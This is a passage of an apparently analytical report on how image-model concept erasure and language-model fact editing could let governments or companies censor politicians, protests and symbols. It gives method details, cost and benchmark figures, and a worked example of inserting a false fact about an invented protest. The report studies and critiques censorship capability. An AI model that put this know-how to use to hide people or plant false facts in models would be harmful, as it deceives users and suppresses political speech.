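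Governments that censor people usually target many of them. In *SPEED*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well five methods erase many faces at once from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The methods were UCE, RECE and their own SPEED, which calculate their edits, and MACE and Concept Ablation, which train the model. They removed 10, 50 and 100 celebrities, generated 500 pictures of the targets each time, and counted how many a face classifier could still recognise. Before the edits, the classifier recognised about 90 per cent.

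| Method | Time for 10 people | Time for 50 | Time for 100 | Targets still recognised after the edit for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 1.5 seconds | 1.8 seconds | 2.1 seconds | 0% |
| RECE | 2.5 seconds | 6.3 seconds | 11 seconds | 2.4% |
| SPEED | 3.8 seconds | 4.2 seconds | 5 seconds | 5.9% |
| MACE | 3.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.8% |
| Concept Ablation | 15 minutes | 75 minutes | 2.5 hours | 42.9% |

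UCE was the fastest and removed every target, but only 21 per cent of pictures of other celebrities were still recognisable afterwards, compared with 86 per cent with SPEED.

SPEED, by Li and colleagues, avoids most of that damage by requiring that the change to the matrix, Δ, has no effect on the preserved concepts, whereas UCE only keeps them as close to unchanged as possible. If *C*₀ is a matrix with the preserved concepts' embeddings side by side, then Δ*C*₀ must equal zero. The directions that remain free are called the null space, and their number equals the length of an embedding minus the number of independent directions among the preserved concepts.

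In the example with two numbers per word, preserving only "person" leaves one free direction, which the edit can use to remove the dissident. If the editor also preserves the activist, the two protected embeddings span the plane and leave no room for any change. A real model also loses free directions as the preserve list grows, but more slowly.

Li and colleagues therefore filter the preserve list. They calculate a trial edit that ignores the list, measure how far it moves each listed concept, and keep only the concepts that move more than average. A politician whose embedding is close to the dissident's would stay on the list, while a teapot would probably drop out. They then add slight variations of the remaining concepts, so that the protection covers more than the exact words. Finally, they keep the outputs unchanged for the marker that begins every prompt and for the empty prompt, because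 the model uses both regardless of what the user types.

Erasing 100 people with SPEED took 1.2 seconds longer than erasing 10. The slowest method in the table takes two and a half hours on one GPU, which would cost five dollars at the two dollars per GPU-hour that the developers of Z-Image assumed for their training run. A company that follows the Chinese national standard would also need a new safety assessment when it adds a name, and that would take far longer than any of these edits.

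The substitute can be another specific person or character. Li and colleagues edited a larger model, Stable Diffusion XL, to draw Batman when prompted for "Superman", which they describe as editing the model's knowledge. An editor could use the same method to make a dissident's name produce another specific person's face, which would mislead users more than a generic stranger's face would.

### Flux, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Infinity

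The first methods were designed for diffusion models with separate cross-attention layers. Many newer models lack these layers, and some no longer use diffusion. Infinity, for example, predicts each piece of an image from the pieces before it, much as a language model generates text. Researchers have since adapted the older methods. Grebe and colleagues used UCE on Flux in their Merkel test, and Li and colleagues adapted SPEED to Stable Diffusion 3.

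*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) introduces BLOCK, a method designed from the start for the newer models. Flux, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Infinity all have a narrow layer between the text encoder and the main network that produces the image. BLOCK replaces this layer with a transcoder, a small network that imitates the original layer but splits its computation into separate features.

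The transcoder expands the incoming text signal into 16 times as many features, keeps the 32 strongest for each token and sets the rest to zero. It then adds up the contributions of those 32 to produce the output. Kumar and colleagues trained it on 17,600 short prompts by running them through the text encoder and recording the original layer's output. They didn't have to run the large image network during training, which reduced the computation needed.

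To remove a concept, the program passes the concept's name through the transcoder and records which features become active. It then changes those features' contributions so that their combined output matches the output for an empty prompt. The rest of the model therefore receives the same signal it would if the user had not typed the name. Because each word activates only a few features, most other words should be unaffected.

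| Model | Preparing the transcoder, once per model | Removing each concept | Added time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 101 minutes | 0.7 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| Flux | 90 minutes | 1 second | 0.4 seconds |
| Infinity-2B | 11 minutes | 0.3 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Infinity-8B | 13 minutes | 0.3 seconds | 0.2 seconds |

Kumar and colleagues found that UCE needed at most five seconds of preparation and half a second per concept on the same models, so speed is no reason for a company to prefer the newer method, BLOCK. On Flux, however, UCE used 10 gigabytes of extra memory, compared with 1.9 for BLOCK.

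The case for BLOCK depends on how well it removes its targets, and the evidence on that is mixed. Kumar and colleagues tested styles and objects, and scored each edit by the share of images in which a classifier did not recognise the target. On Flux, BLOCK scored 88.6 for styles and UCE scored 67.4. But the classifier recognised the requested style in only 31.8 per cent of images from the unedited Flux, so the unedited model would have scored about 68. UCE therefore had essentially no effect on styles, and BLOCK improved on the unedited model by about 20 points.

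The object scores are more informative, because the classifier recognised 95.3 per cent of objects before the edit. On Flux, BLOCK scored 93.2 and UCE 87.5. UCE did better on Stable Diffusion 3.5, scoring 84.5 to BLOCK's 68. None of these tests involved a person's face. UCE removed Merkel from Flux completely, so a poor score on styles is weak evidence of how well a method would remove a politician.

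Kumar and colleagues also removed up to ten concepts one after another. UCE did steadily worse as edits accumulated, while BLOCK gave the same result whether it removed the concepts together or in sequence. BLOCK therefore seems well suited to a censor whose list grows every month. However, a company that keeps its original weights can avoid the problem with UCE by applying the full list to those weights each time, which takes only seconds.

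A company could also train the transcoder before it knows which names it will have to remove. Kumar and colleagues tried this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 by training on five styles and removing ten. The score was 71.2 for styles in the training prompts and 52.6 for the others. The unedited model would have scored about 38, so removal still worked on unfamiliar styles, but much less well.

An outsider could notice BLOCK more easily than UCE. UCE leaves every matrix the same size, so the edited file has the same structure as an unedited one. BLOCK adds a component that the original design did not have and increases storage by 0.5 to 2.2 gigabytes. Anyone who knows the standard design of Flux could see that a layer had been replaced, even without knowing which names were missing. Kumar and colleagues present the built-in transcoder as an advantage over add-on modules, which a user can detach. A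 user could presumably restore the original layer from an earlier download, but not if the model was only ever published with the transcoder.

### Turning a written policy into changed weights

With all of these methods, the editor must decide which words to list. *Moderator* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which an administrator writes a rule stating what the model should not draw, what should happen instead and why. The software then produces new weights for the model. The target can be an object, an action, a style or a combination of these, and the edited model can remove it, replace it or cover it with a mosaic.

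One example Wang and colleagues use to explain their policy language concerns fake pictures of Donald Trump's arrest, which circulated in 2023. A rule can replace "Fighting with police" with "Standing with police" whenever the picture shows Trump, and give "political propaganda" as the reason. Another version keeps the fight and replaces Donald Trump with Donald Duck. In tests with users, the researchers used less contentious targets, such as Tom Hanks, Mickey Mouse and a kiss.

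Moderator first has the original model generate about 120 pictures of the forbidden content. It then trains a copy of the model on those pictures, so that the copy gets better at drawing that content. Next, it subtracts the original weights from the copy's weights to get a task vector, which represents the skill of drawing the forbidden content. Finally, it subtracts the task vector from the original model's weights, moving them in the opposite direction from the training and making the model worse at drawing that content.

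Combinations need more care, because a rule against Trump fighting the police should not remove Trump or police officers from other pictures. Wang and colleagues calculate three task vectors, one for each part and one for the combination, and set

θ_new = θ + *s* · (τ_A + τ_B − τ_AB),

where θ stands for the original weights and *s* for a strength between 0 and 1. Subtracting τ_AB removes the combination. Adding τ_A and τ_B restores what the subtraction would otherwise take away from each part.

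This matters for political events because many combine ordinary things. Tiananmen Square is a tourist sight, and tanks appear in many harmless pictures. A censor trying to erase the 1989 crackdown would want the model to keep drawing both and fail only when they appear together. With Moderator, "Tiananmen Square" would be A, "tanks in the street" would be B, and the two together would be AB. With UCE, the editor would map a phrase for the event to something harmless and put the square on the preserve list, but the overlap between the two phrases could cause the same trouble as with the dissident and the activist. Wang and colleagues did not test an event of this kind, so it is unknown how cleanly the parts would separate.

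Users can also avoid a forbidden word by using a synonym, a more specific term or a description. Moderator therefore uses a language model to expand each rule before training begins. In one example from the paper, a command expands "American politician" into 30 more specific targets, so the language model, rather than the administrator, would choose which politicians to suppress. Wang and colleagues used Vicuna-13B because it was uncensored, and a more restricted model might have refused to write about the forbidden content.

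The whole procedure took up to 16 minutes for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 30 minutes for Stable Diffusion XL on one V100, an older data-centre processor. Fourteen volunteers acting as administrators needed an average of 2.11 minutes and 2.29 attempts to write a rule that passed a set of test prompts. Wang and colleagues also applied up to 20 rules to the same model. It still suppressed the targets but drew unrelated things less well.

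Wang and colleagues then asked 32 other people to try to get forbidden pictures out of the edited models. After 15 attempts, 65 per cent had failed, and the rest had needed 8.3 times as many attempts as with the original model. The study assumes that the administrator controls the model and that users can only send it prompts. This is true of a website or a locked phone, but not of an open-weight model, which users can continue to train.

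Before designing the system, Wang and colleagues studied 153 problematic prompts and the rules of social media platforms and several countries, and identified 24 possible purposes for moderating an image model. Along with violence, fraud and copyright, the list includes "National unity and sovereignty", "Political propaganda" and "Falsified history". For national unity and sovereignty, they suggest removing or replacing objects, and note that China treats content that threatens national unity as illegal while the United States and Britain have no similar rule. Their wording is very close to that of Article 4 of China's Interim Measures.

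Wang and colleagues acknowledge that others could use Moderator for censorship. They call for transparent policies and oversight, and describe the reason stated in each rule as a first step. This safeguard is weak because the administrator can type any reason and the software does not check it. The reason is also part of the rule, so a company that publishes the edited weights without the rules would give users no explanation.

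### Erasing political leaders

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, tested erasure on political figures as a group. Their benchmark contains 6,432 prompts meant to make image models produce risky pictures, sorted into 14 categories. They based the categories on the usage policies of seven companies and services, including OpenAI, Midjourney, Google and Meta. Two categories come under "political sensitivity", which is listed alongside pornography, violence and copyright infringement.

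The first category, "political figures", covers "any image depicting political leaders or public officials", so an official portrait counts as a risk. The most frequent names in the prompts include Trump, Putin, Biden, Kim Jong-un, Xi Jinping and Merkel. The second category, "political metaphor", covers images that express political views or criticism through symbols. Its most frequent keywords include "satire", "caricature", "critique" and "Brexit". For more than half of these prompts, the annotators' reason was that the image mocks, criticises or symbolically attacks a political system, ideology or event.

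Unedited models readily draw political figures and political metaphor. Zhang and colleagues generated two images per prompt and counted the prompt as successful if a detector found the risky content in at least one. Across eight open models, success rates ranged from 83 to 97 per cent for political figures and from 85 to 94 per cent for political metaphor. The detector agreed with human labels about 96 per cent of the time for political figures, so the success rates for that category are fairly reliable.

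The erasure test used several methods to try to remove 50 political keywords from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The original model had succeeded on 91.4 per cent of the prompts about political figures. After the UCE edit it succeeded on 23.9 per cent, and after the SPEED edit on 20.1 per cent. The RECE edit made the model unusable. Some of the remaining successes may show leaders who were not among the 50 keywords, because the benchmark names about 200 political figures. The test shows that a single edit can suppress most of a long list of politicians, though less thoroughly than the edits that removed only Merkel from Flux.

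Zhang and colleagues also tested filters with the same model. A simple keyword filter, which blocks any prompt that contains a listed word, reduced the success rate for political figures to 17.8 per cent, slightly lower than either edit did. The comparison favours the filter, because they compiled its list from the names in the benchmark's prompts. Even so, a company that runs its own service would gain nothing on this test by editing the weights.

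The researchers tested erasure only on the figures, not on political metaphor, because they say existing methods are designed for risks with explicit visual elements. UCE needs a word or phrase whose output it can redirect, but a satirical picture may contain only a bear, a crown and a balloon, each of which is harmless in other pictures. Someone could erase the word "caricature", but users could still describe the scene. The keyword filter reduced the share of successful prompts in this category from 88.6 to 18.9 per cent, partly because the benchmark's prompts often use words such as "satirical". A user trying to avoid the filter would leave those words out.

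## Whether an edited image model has lost the concept, and what else it loses

An edited model that draws a stranger when someone types the dissident's name may still be able to draw the dissident. Some edits only cut the link between the name and the face, while others make the face unlikely whatever the user types. If *F* stands for all the pictures that show the dissident, cutting the link means

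P(*F* | the dissident's name) ≈ 0,

and removing the face means

P(*F* | *c*) ≈ 0 for every prompt *c*.

Researchers who type a name and check the image, as in the Merkel test, learn only whether the name still produces the person's face. That may be enough for a model on a company's website, but people who download an open-weight model can do more than type prompts, so they may be able to recover a face that the edit left in the weights.

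### Looking for the concept without its name

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways an edit can erase a concept. "Guidance-based avoidance" cuts the link between the name and the picture by changing what the name contributes to each step of drawing, so the model draws something else. "Destruction-based removal" removes the picture itself. The name still steers the model towards the concept, but the model can no longer produce it and produces something similar instead.

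To tell the two apart, they used seven methods to remove ten kinds of object and three artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and looked for traces of each concept. In one test, a program searched for other inputs that would bring the concept back. In another, the original model began a picture and the edited model finished it. They also made the drawing process more random and kept the best match from several attempts. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the concept, according to the May 2025 preprint. It was 78 per cent for the unedited model.

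| Method | Prompt with the concept's name | Search for other inputs | Finishing a picture the original model began | Extra randomness | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion, cross-attention weights | 3.6 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion, other weights | 1.0 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
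| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

All seven methods look successful when the prompt is the concept's name. But a search for other inputs brought the concept back in 71.2 per cent of pictures from the UCE model, almost as often as the unedited model drew it. RECE, which repeats a calculation like UCE's to catch inputs that still work, did only a little better. Both versions of Erased Stable Diffusion also left clear traces of the concept. These methods mostly cut the link between the name and the concept, leaving the concept in the model.

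Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at producing the concept, and almost nothing it erased came back. STEREO, which looks for inputs that revive the concept and trains against them, and the task vector, which subtracts the ability to draw it, also held up well in most tests. But these three methods did the most harm to unrelated concepts. The classifier recognised those in 52.2 per cent of pictures after gradient ascent, compared with 75 per cent after UCE.

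The results also depend on the test. A different search recovered the concept from the UCE model in only 26.8 per cent of pictures. STEREO's rate rose from 3.2 to 21.2 per cent when the original model generated more of the picture before the edited model finished it. The task vector model could still fill in missing parts of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* recognisably, although the search had found little. In the final version of the study, which draws on more than 100,000 generated pictures, Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods steer the model away from a concept without removing it.

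Their 13 concepts include no people. In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve editing methods and found that a model often keeps its visual knowledge of a concept after an edit has cut the link between that knowledge and the text. They tried two of the methods on three celebrities and found the same.

An edit that only cuts the link may be enough for a company that wants to censor a model. Under the Chinese national standard, assessors put questions to a model and judge its answers, so such an edit could pass. The company would then have little reason to choose a more thorough method that spoils other pictures.

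### Training the concept back in

People who have the weights can also retrain an edited model. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) erased ten kinds of object and five artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tried to restore them by briefly training the edited models in two ways. A classifier recognised the objects in 74.9 per cent of the unedited model's pictures.

| Edit | Recognised after the edit | After one kind of retraining | After the other |
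|---|---|---|---|
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

In timing tests on one object, every recovery run took less than seven minutes on a single consumer graphics card. Recovery varied greatly between objects. After the UCE edit, one kind of retraining brought French horns back to 99 per cent, but the tench, a fish, to only 4.5 per cent, compared with 68 per cent in the original model.

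Liu and Zhang take the quick recovery as a sign that the edits suppressed the concepts without eliminating them. But further training can also teach a model something new, and one of their two methods used example pictures of the target. Recovery through further training is therefore weaker evidence of what the edit left behind than the tests by Lu and colleagues, which left the edited weights unchanged.

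For censorship, the distinction matters little in practice. Anyone with a downloaded copy, some skill and a reason to suspect an edit could probably recover the dissident's face, whether the model had kept it or had to relearn it. The edit would still affect everyone who uses the model through an app or website whose operator has not retrained it, and users who do not know that anything is missing.

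### Damage to neighbouring concepts

In the Merkel test, the edit also made other politicians harder to recognise. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of damage in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, using 5,056 prompts about 79 everyday objects in different sizes, colours and materials. They tested six erasure methods, including UCE, RECE and Erased Stable Diffusion. A classifier recognised the concepts the model was meant to keep in about 92 per cent of pictures before an edit and in 53 to 67 per cent afterwards, with UCE the best of the six. Concepts closer to the target were damaged more. After the researchers erased "blue couch", for example, the models could no longer draw a blue chair.

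The edits also missed much of what they should have removed. Models that no longer drew a bird when asked for "a bird" still drew one when asked for "a red bird". Broad categories were even harder to remove. After "vehicle" was erased, prompts for particular vehicles, such as cars, worked almost as well as before. In eight of the eleven categories, prompts for particular members of the category succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time with nearly every erasure method.

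Attributes sometimes moved to another object. When the prompt described a wooden bench and a bird, an edited model left out the bench and drew a wooden bird. The second object took on the first one's attribute in about 35 per cent of pictures before the edits and between 52 and 61 per cent after them.

Some researchers have tried to limit the damage by editing more narrowly. Localised methods act only on the part of the picture where the target appears, but *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that they can still weaken closely related concepts. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the problem to mapping every target to the same generic substitute. Their method chooses a different substitute for each target and does less harm to unrelated concepts. An editor using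 it would replace each banned politician with whichever concept disturbed other faces least, rather than turning them all into "person".

Erasure can be harder in larger models. Stable Diffusion XL has 340 million key and value weights in its cross-attention layers, compared with 19 million in version 1.5. In *Empty Space*, Novello and Tonello (2026) used UCE to erase Van Gogh's style from the larger model, but a classifier still recognised it in 86 per cent of pictures. Their method reduced that to 72 per cent, but it also cut recognition of Picasso's style from 100 to 58 per cent. Size can't be the whole explanation, because UCE removed Merkel completely from Flux, a model with 12 billion weights.

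### How many edits a model can take

A censor who wants to erase many concepts also needs to know how the damage grows with their number. In 2023, Gandikota and colleagues used a single UCE edit to erase some of 1,000 artists and put the rest on the preserve list. They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs (lower is better). The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt (higher is better).

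| Artists erased at once | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.49 | 31.32 |
| 100 | 15.09 | 30.08 |
| 500 | 72.40 | 21.06 |
| 1,000 | 85.48 | 16.79 |

Quality held up with 100 artists erased and had collapsed at 500. No figures are reported in between, so the limit could lie anywhere in that range. The preserve list also shrank as the list of erased artists grew, which may have made the collapse worse.

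These figures describe an early method and one large edit. Real lists grow, and a company may edit the same model more than once. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 one after another. They then asked an AI model to name the people in pictures of those celebrities and of 100 others whom the edits should have left intact.

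| Method | Erased celebrities still recognised | Other celebrities still recognised | CLIP score on unrelated scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 88.0% | 70.6% | 26.5 |
| UCE | 0% | 0% | 13.2 |
| RECE | 0% | 0% | 16.3 |
| Concept Ablation | 0% | 0% | 24.3 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 23.0% | 12.9% | 22.0 |
| SPEED | 0.3% | 54.4% | 22.1 |
| CEASE (their own method) | 3.5% | 65.9% | 26.2 |

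UCE erased everyone, including the people it should have kept. After the full sequence, the model produced black images or noise both for Hillary Clinton, who was on the erased list, and for an ordinary scene. With Concept Ablation, ordinary scenes came out fairly well, but none of the other celebrities was recognisable. Testing that model only on landscapes and street scenes could miss the damage.

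The cause is easy to see in the arithmetic. Each edit adds a change Δ to the matrix, so after *N* edits the output for an unrelated word *c* has moved by

Δ₁*c* + Δ₂*c* + … + Δ_N*c*.

Suppose each edit moves the output by a distance of 1. If 100 edits all move it in the same direction, the total movement is 100. If each edit moves it at right angles to all the others, the total is √100 = 10. Preserve lists prevent this movement only for the words they cover.

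Wu and colleagues found two reasons why the changes add up. First, every edit replaces its target with the same substitute, "person", and slightly changes the output for that word. These changes affect any prompt whose embedding overlaps with "person". Second, the edits tend to push outputs in similar directions. CEASE therefore forbids any change to the substitute and, when it detects interference, turns the new edit away from the main directions of earlier ones. Protecting the substitute helped more, and on its own raised recognition of the other celebrities from 54.4 to 65.2 per cent.

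CEASE shows that the collapse under UCE isn't inevitable. However, Wu and colleagues tested only up to 100 edits, and only on the Stable Diffusion family. They name Flux as a next step.

Methods that train the model have the same weakness. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that two of them worked well for a single concept, but the models rapidly lost unrelated concepts as more requests arrived. The weights drifted further than when the researchers erased the same concepts together. Yet editing in sequence can remove a target more completely. Models still drew bear-like objects after Saha and colleagues erased 63 variants of "teddy bear" at once, but none drew a teddy bear after they erased the variants one by one.

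Applying the full list to the original weights each time keeps damage from building up, but a single edit can still cover only a limited number of names.

### A person, an event and a symbol

Lu and colleagues warn that others could misuse erasure to suppress "culturally or politically significant concepts". They did not test any such concepts, and Saha and colleagues left people out of their benchmark, so the following comparison is an inference from tests on celebrities, objects and styles.

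A person with a distinctive name is probably the easiest target. Most users who want a picture of a particular dissident will type the name, and the name rarely means anything else. The tests on Merkel and on the 100 celebrities suggest that editing can suppress a face almost completely when the prompt contains the name. The unintended damage would probably be mainly to images of people whose names have similar embeddings, like the fellow activist in the UCE example. If the dissident shares a name with many other people, the edit would affect images of them too.

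An event seems the hardest of the three targets to remove completely, especially if it shares its name with a place. If the editor erases "Tiananmen Square", the model may lose the tourist sight too, and users could still describe the 1989 crackdown in other words, just as prompts for cars got around the edit for "vehicle". If the editor erases a longer phrase about the crackdown, the square becomes the nearest neighbour, in the same position as the blue chair. Erasing more descriptions one at a time would probably suppress the event more thoroughly but cause more damage with each edit.

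Removing a symbol that also has innocent uses would probably cause the most collateral damage. Protesters in Hong Kong carried yellow umbrellas in 2014, and the umbrella became a symbol of their movement. A yellow umbrella at a protest looks the same as one on a rainy street, so an edit that worked perfectly would remove both. An imperfect edit might also affect red umbrellas and yellow raincoats, or turn another object in the picture yellow. Better methods can reduce the damage from removing a person, since most of it comes from mistakes in the edit, but much of the damage from removing a symbol would remain even if the edit made no mistakes.

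An editor could try to remove only the combination of umbrellas and demonstrators, using task vectors as Moderator does. If this worked, the model could still draw umbrellas on a rainy street, but it could also still draw the umbrella as a protest symbol in any setting the editor had not thought of. Removing a flag that belongs to a single movement would be more like removing a person's name, because the flag has few innocent uses that the edit could damage.

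### Edits and the official keyword list

The Chinese standard requires a library of at least 10,000 keywords. The largest UCE edit, which ruined the model, had a tenth as many targets, and the sequence Wu and colleagues tested had a hundredth as many. Even the minimum for the three plainly political risks, 600 keywords, is above the number at which UCE collapsed.

There are probably fewer concepts to remove than keywords, however, because several keywords may be spellings or nicknames of one person, and many are probably slogans or ideas with no fixed appearance. If one keyword in twenty stood for a distinct face, flag or event, the 600 political keywords would yield 30 targets, which current methods could handle. The full library would yield 500, five times the longest sequence in the CEASE tests.

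The standard also requires weekly updates. A company that edited in one new name each week, always starting from the latest version of its model, would reach 100 edits in just under two years. Nobody has shown what happens to a model after that, even with CEASE. On this evidence, a company could write a short list of faces into the weights, but it would still need a filter for most of the library.

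## Editing and unlearning facts in language models

Political keyword lists consist largely of slogans, ideas and events that people mostly read and write about, so a company that has to clean up its model's raw output must also change what the model writes. Researchers could already rewrite single facts in language models in 2022, a year before UCE appeared. Two methods from that year, ROME and MEMIT, are still common starting points, and UCE's mathematics is based partly on MEMIT's.

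### How an editor rewrites a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Space Needle", "is in the city of" and "Seattle". To find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls such facts, they scrambled the subject's name inside the model until it no longer gave the right answer. They then restored one internal signal at a time and measured how much of the answer came back. Signals just before the answer were decisive, as expected, and so were those from the middle feed-forward layers as the model processed the last token of the subject's name.

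ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) treats one of these layers as a store of keys and values. The key *k* is a list of numbers that represents the name, and the layer's matrix *W* turns it into a value *Wk*, which carries what the model recalls about the name. An edit has three steps:

1. The program runs the name through the model after 50 short random texts and averages the resulting keys to get *k\**.
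2. It searches for a value *v\** that makes the model give the new answer.
3. It changes the matrix so that *k\** returns *v\**:

*W*_new = *W* + (*v\** − *Wk\**) (*C*⁻¹*k\**)ᵀ / [(*C*⁻¹*k\**)ᵀ*k\**]

*C* summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and its inverse makes the change smaller in directions that other keys often use. The added matrix has rank one, meaning it is a single column multiplied by a single row.

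Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one for every statement and for 96.4 per cent of rewordings. For similar subjects, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4 per cent of the time, down from 78.1 per cent before the edit.

ROME changes one fact at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, changes thousands together. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME forces the key to return exactly the new value, whereas MEMIT minimises the total squared error. The change to the matrix is

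Δ = *RK*₁ᵀ (*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

*K*₁ holds the keys of all the facts to change, *R* holds the differences between their new and current values, and *C*₀ represents the associations the layer should keep. MEMIT spreads the change roughly equally over several layers, working upwards from layer 3 to layer 8 in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. Gandikota and colleagues generalised this formula to get UCE, in which the editor's preserve list replaces *C*₀.

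The editing method MEMIT inserted 10,000 false facts into GPT-J in about seven and a half hours. The edited model preferred the false answer 98.9 per cent of the time, but the rate at which it preferred the correct answer about similar, unedited subjects fell from 83.5 to 73.7 per cent. The Chinese standard also requires at least 10,000 entries in its keyword library, but a keyword is much broader than a fact. A single protest has a date, a place, demands, leaders and casualties, and each may need its own edit.

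### An invented protest

Suppose a model completes "The aim of the Lantern March was to" with "demand free elections", and a censor wants it to write "celebrate the harvest". The march is invented. To simplify the arithmetic, let each key have two numbers, *C* be the identity matrix, and the layer's output be a single number that measures the true answer's lead over the censor's.

The original matrix is the row (2, 1) and the key for the march's name is (1, 0), so the true answer leads by 2. The censor wants it to trail by 2, so ROME's formula adds −4 × (1, 0), which gives the new row (−2, 1).

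| Wording in the question | Key | Lead of the true answer before | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lantern March" | (1, 0) | 2 | −2 |
| A nickname for the march | (0.6, 0.8) | 2 | −0.4 |
| Its name in Chinese | (0.1, 1) | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The edit reverses the answer for the English name, barely reverses it for the nickname, and does not reverse it for the Chinese name. Each key receives a share of the change that depends on its overlap with *k\**. The nickname receives 60 per cent and the Chinese name 10 per cent.

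Answers to other questions about the march are harder to predict. "When did the Lantern March take place?" contains the edited name, so the layer returns the new value again, and the model may give the old date or a wrong one. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) describes this as a ripple effect in the same entity. A question about an organiser uses that person's key, which the edit may hardly affect, so the model might still say that she went to prison for demanding elections at the march. "Which march demanded free elections?" could also produce the old answer, because ROME's edits work in one direction and the reverse statement needs a second edit.

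One of ROME's safeguards would also hinder a censor. While searching for *v\**, ROME penalises changes to how the model continues "Lantern March is a", so that the subject remains the same kind of thing. The edited model might therefore describe the march as a protest that celebrated the harvest. A censor who wanted the model to describe it as a festival would have to weaken this safeguard.

Researchers test such effects with RippleEdits, a benchmark of about 5,000 edits. Its six criteria, listed in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), include other names for the subject, logical consequences of the edit, and facts that should stay the same. Methods that change weights scored below 50 per cent on related facts, according to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025). A user who asked the edited model several questions about the Lantern March could well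 notice that its answers were inconsistent.

### The same question in another language

The failure with the Chinese name reflects a pattern that Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) measured in *CLM-Bench*. They wrote 1,010 false statements about subjects such as Chinese history and literature, each in Chinese and English. They then used MEMIT to insert 1,000 of these into Qwen2-7B, a model from Alibaba, and scored how closely its answers matched the false statements.

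| Language of the edits | Score in Chinese | Score in English |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 67.6% | 22.4% |
| English | 46.6% | 80.7% |
| Both | 63.9% | 82.1% |

Even the lower scores may overstate how well the edits transferred between languages, because the test counts partial matches. With Llama 3, another method scored about 43 per cent in Chinese and 20 per cent in English whichever language it edited, which suggests that its edits had little effect. MEMIT's scores in the unedited language were almost the same, at 44 and 20 per cent, so its edits probably barely transferred.

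Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, studied why English edits transfer poorly to other languages in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. In Llama, the share of an English edit that reached the German key peaked at about 0.4. The share stayed below 0.08 for Hindi and Urdu, and Chinese fell in between. The values were a bigger obstacle, because even if the whole change reached the Chinese key, it would mostly point in the wrong direction to change the Chinese answer.

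On CounterFact, one of the two test sets, the best method was AlphaEdit, which confines MEMIT's change to directions that should not affect existing knowledge, much as SPEED does for images. After its edits in English, Llama ranked the false answer above the true one 97 per cent of the time in English, 90 per cent in German and 58 per cent in Chinese. On the other set, zsRE, ROME did better than AlphaEdit in all three languages, but its edits succeeded only 51 per cent of the time in Chinese, against 76 per cent in English. Some methods may do better. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) reports that edits made with its method, LangEdit, can carry over to languages the editor did not use.

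A company that edited its model only in Chinese could pass a test in Chinese and still release a model that described the march accurately in English. It could suppress both answers by editing the model in each language, which worked in Qwen2-7B but doubles the number of edits. A difference between languages would be a useful clue to an outside investigator that a model had been edited, although sparse or biased training data in one language could produce the same difference.

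### Damage that the usual tests miss

Language models also deteriorate as edits accumulate. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes using MEMIT to edit up to 2,000 facts in GPT-J, one at a time. The model's answers about similar subjects steadily got worse, and it forgot some earlier edits, though it forgot almost three times as many with ROME. A censor who updates a list every week would therefore have to check old edits as well as new ones.

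Newer methods are not reliably safer. AlphaEdit did well on one of the two test sets that Verma and colleagues used. But when Hu and colleagues used it to make 1,000 Chinese edits to Llama 3, the model scored about 2 per cent both on the new Chinese answers and on unrelated Chinese questions whose answers should not have changed.

Most tests of an edit check a list of related facts chosen in advance, so they can miss damage elsewhere. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) instead checks facts the model already answers correctly, including those with no obvious connection to the update. It reports that popular knowledge propagates more errors. If that holds for political events, the famous ones that a government most wants to suppress may also be the riskiest to edit.

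### Unlearning a fact instead of replacing it

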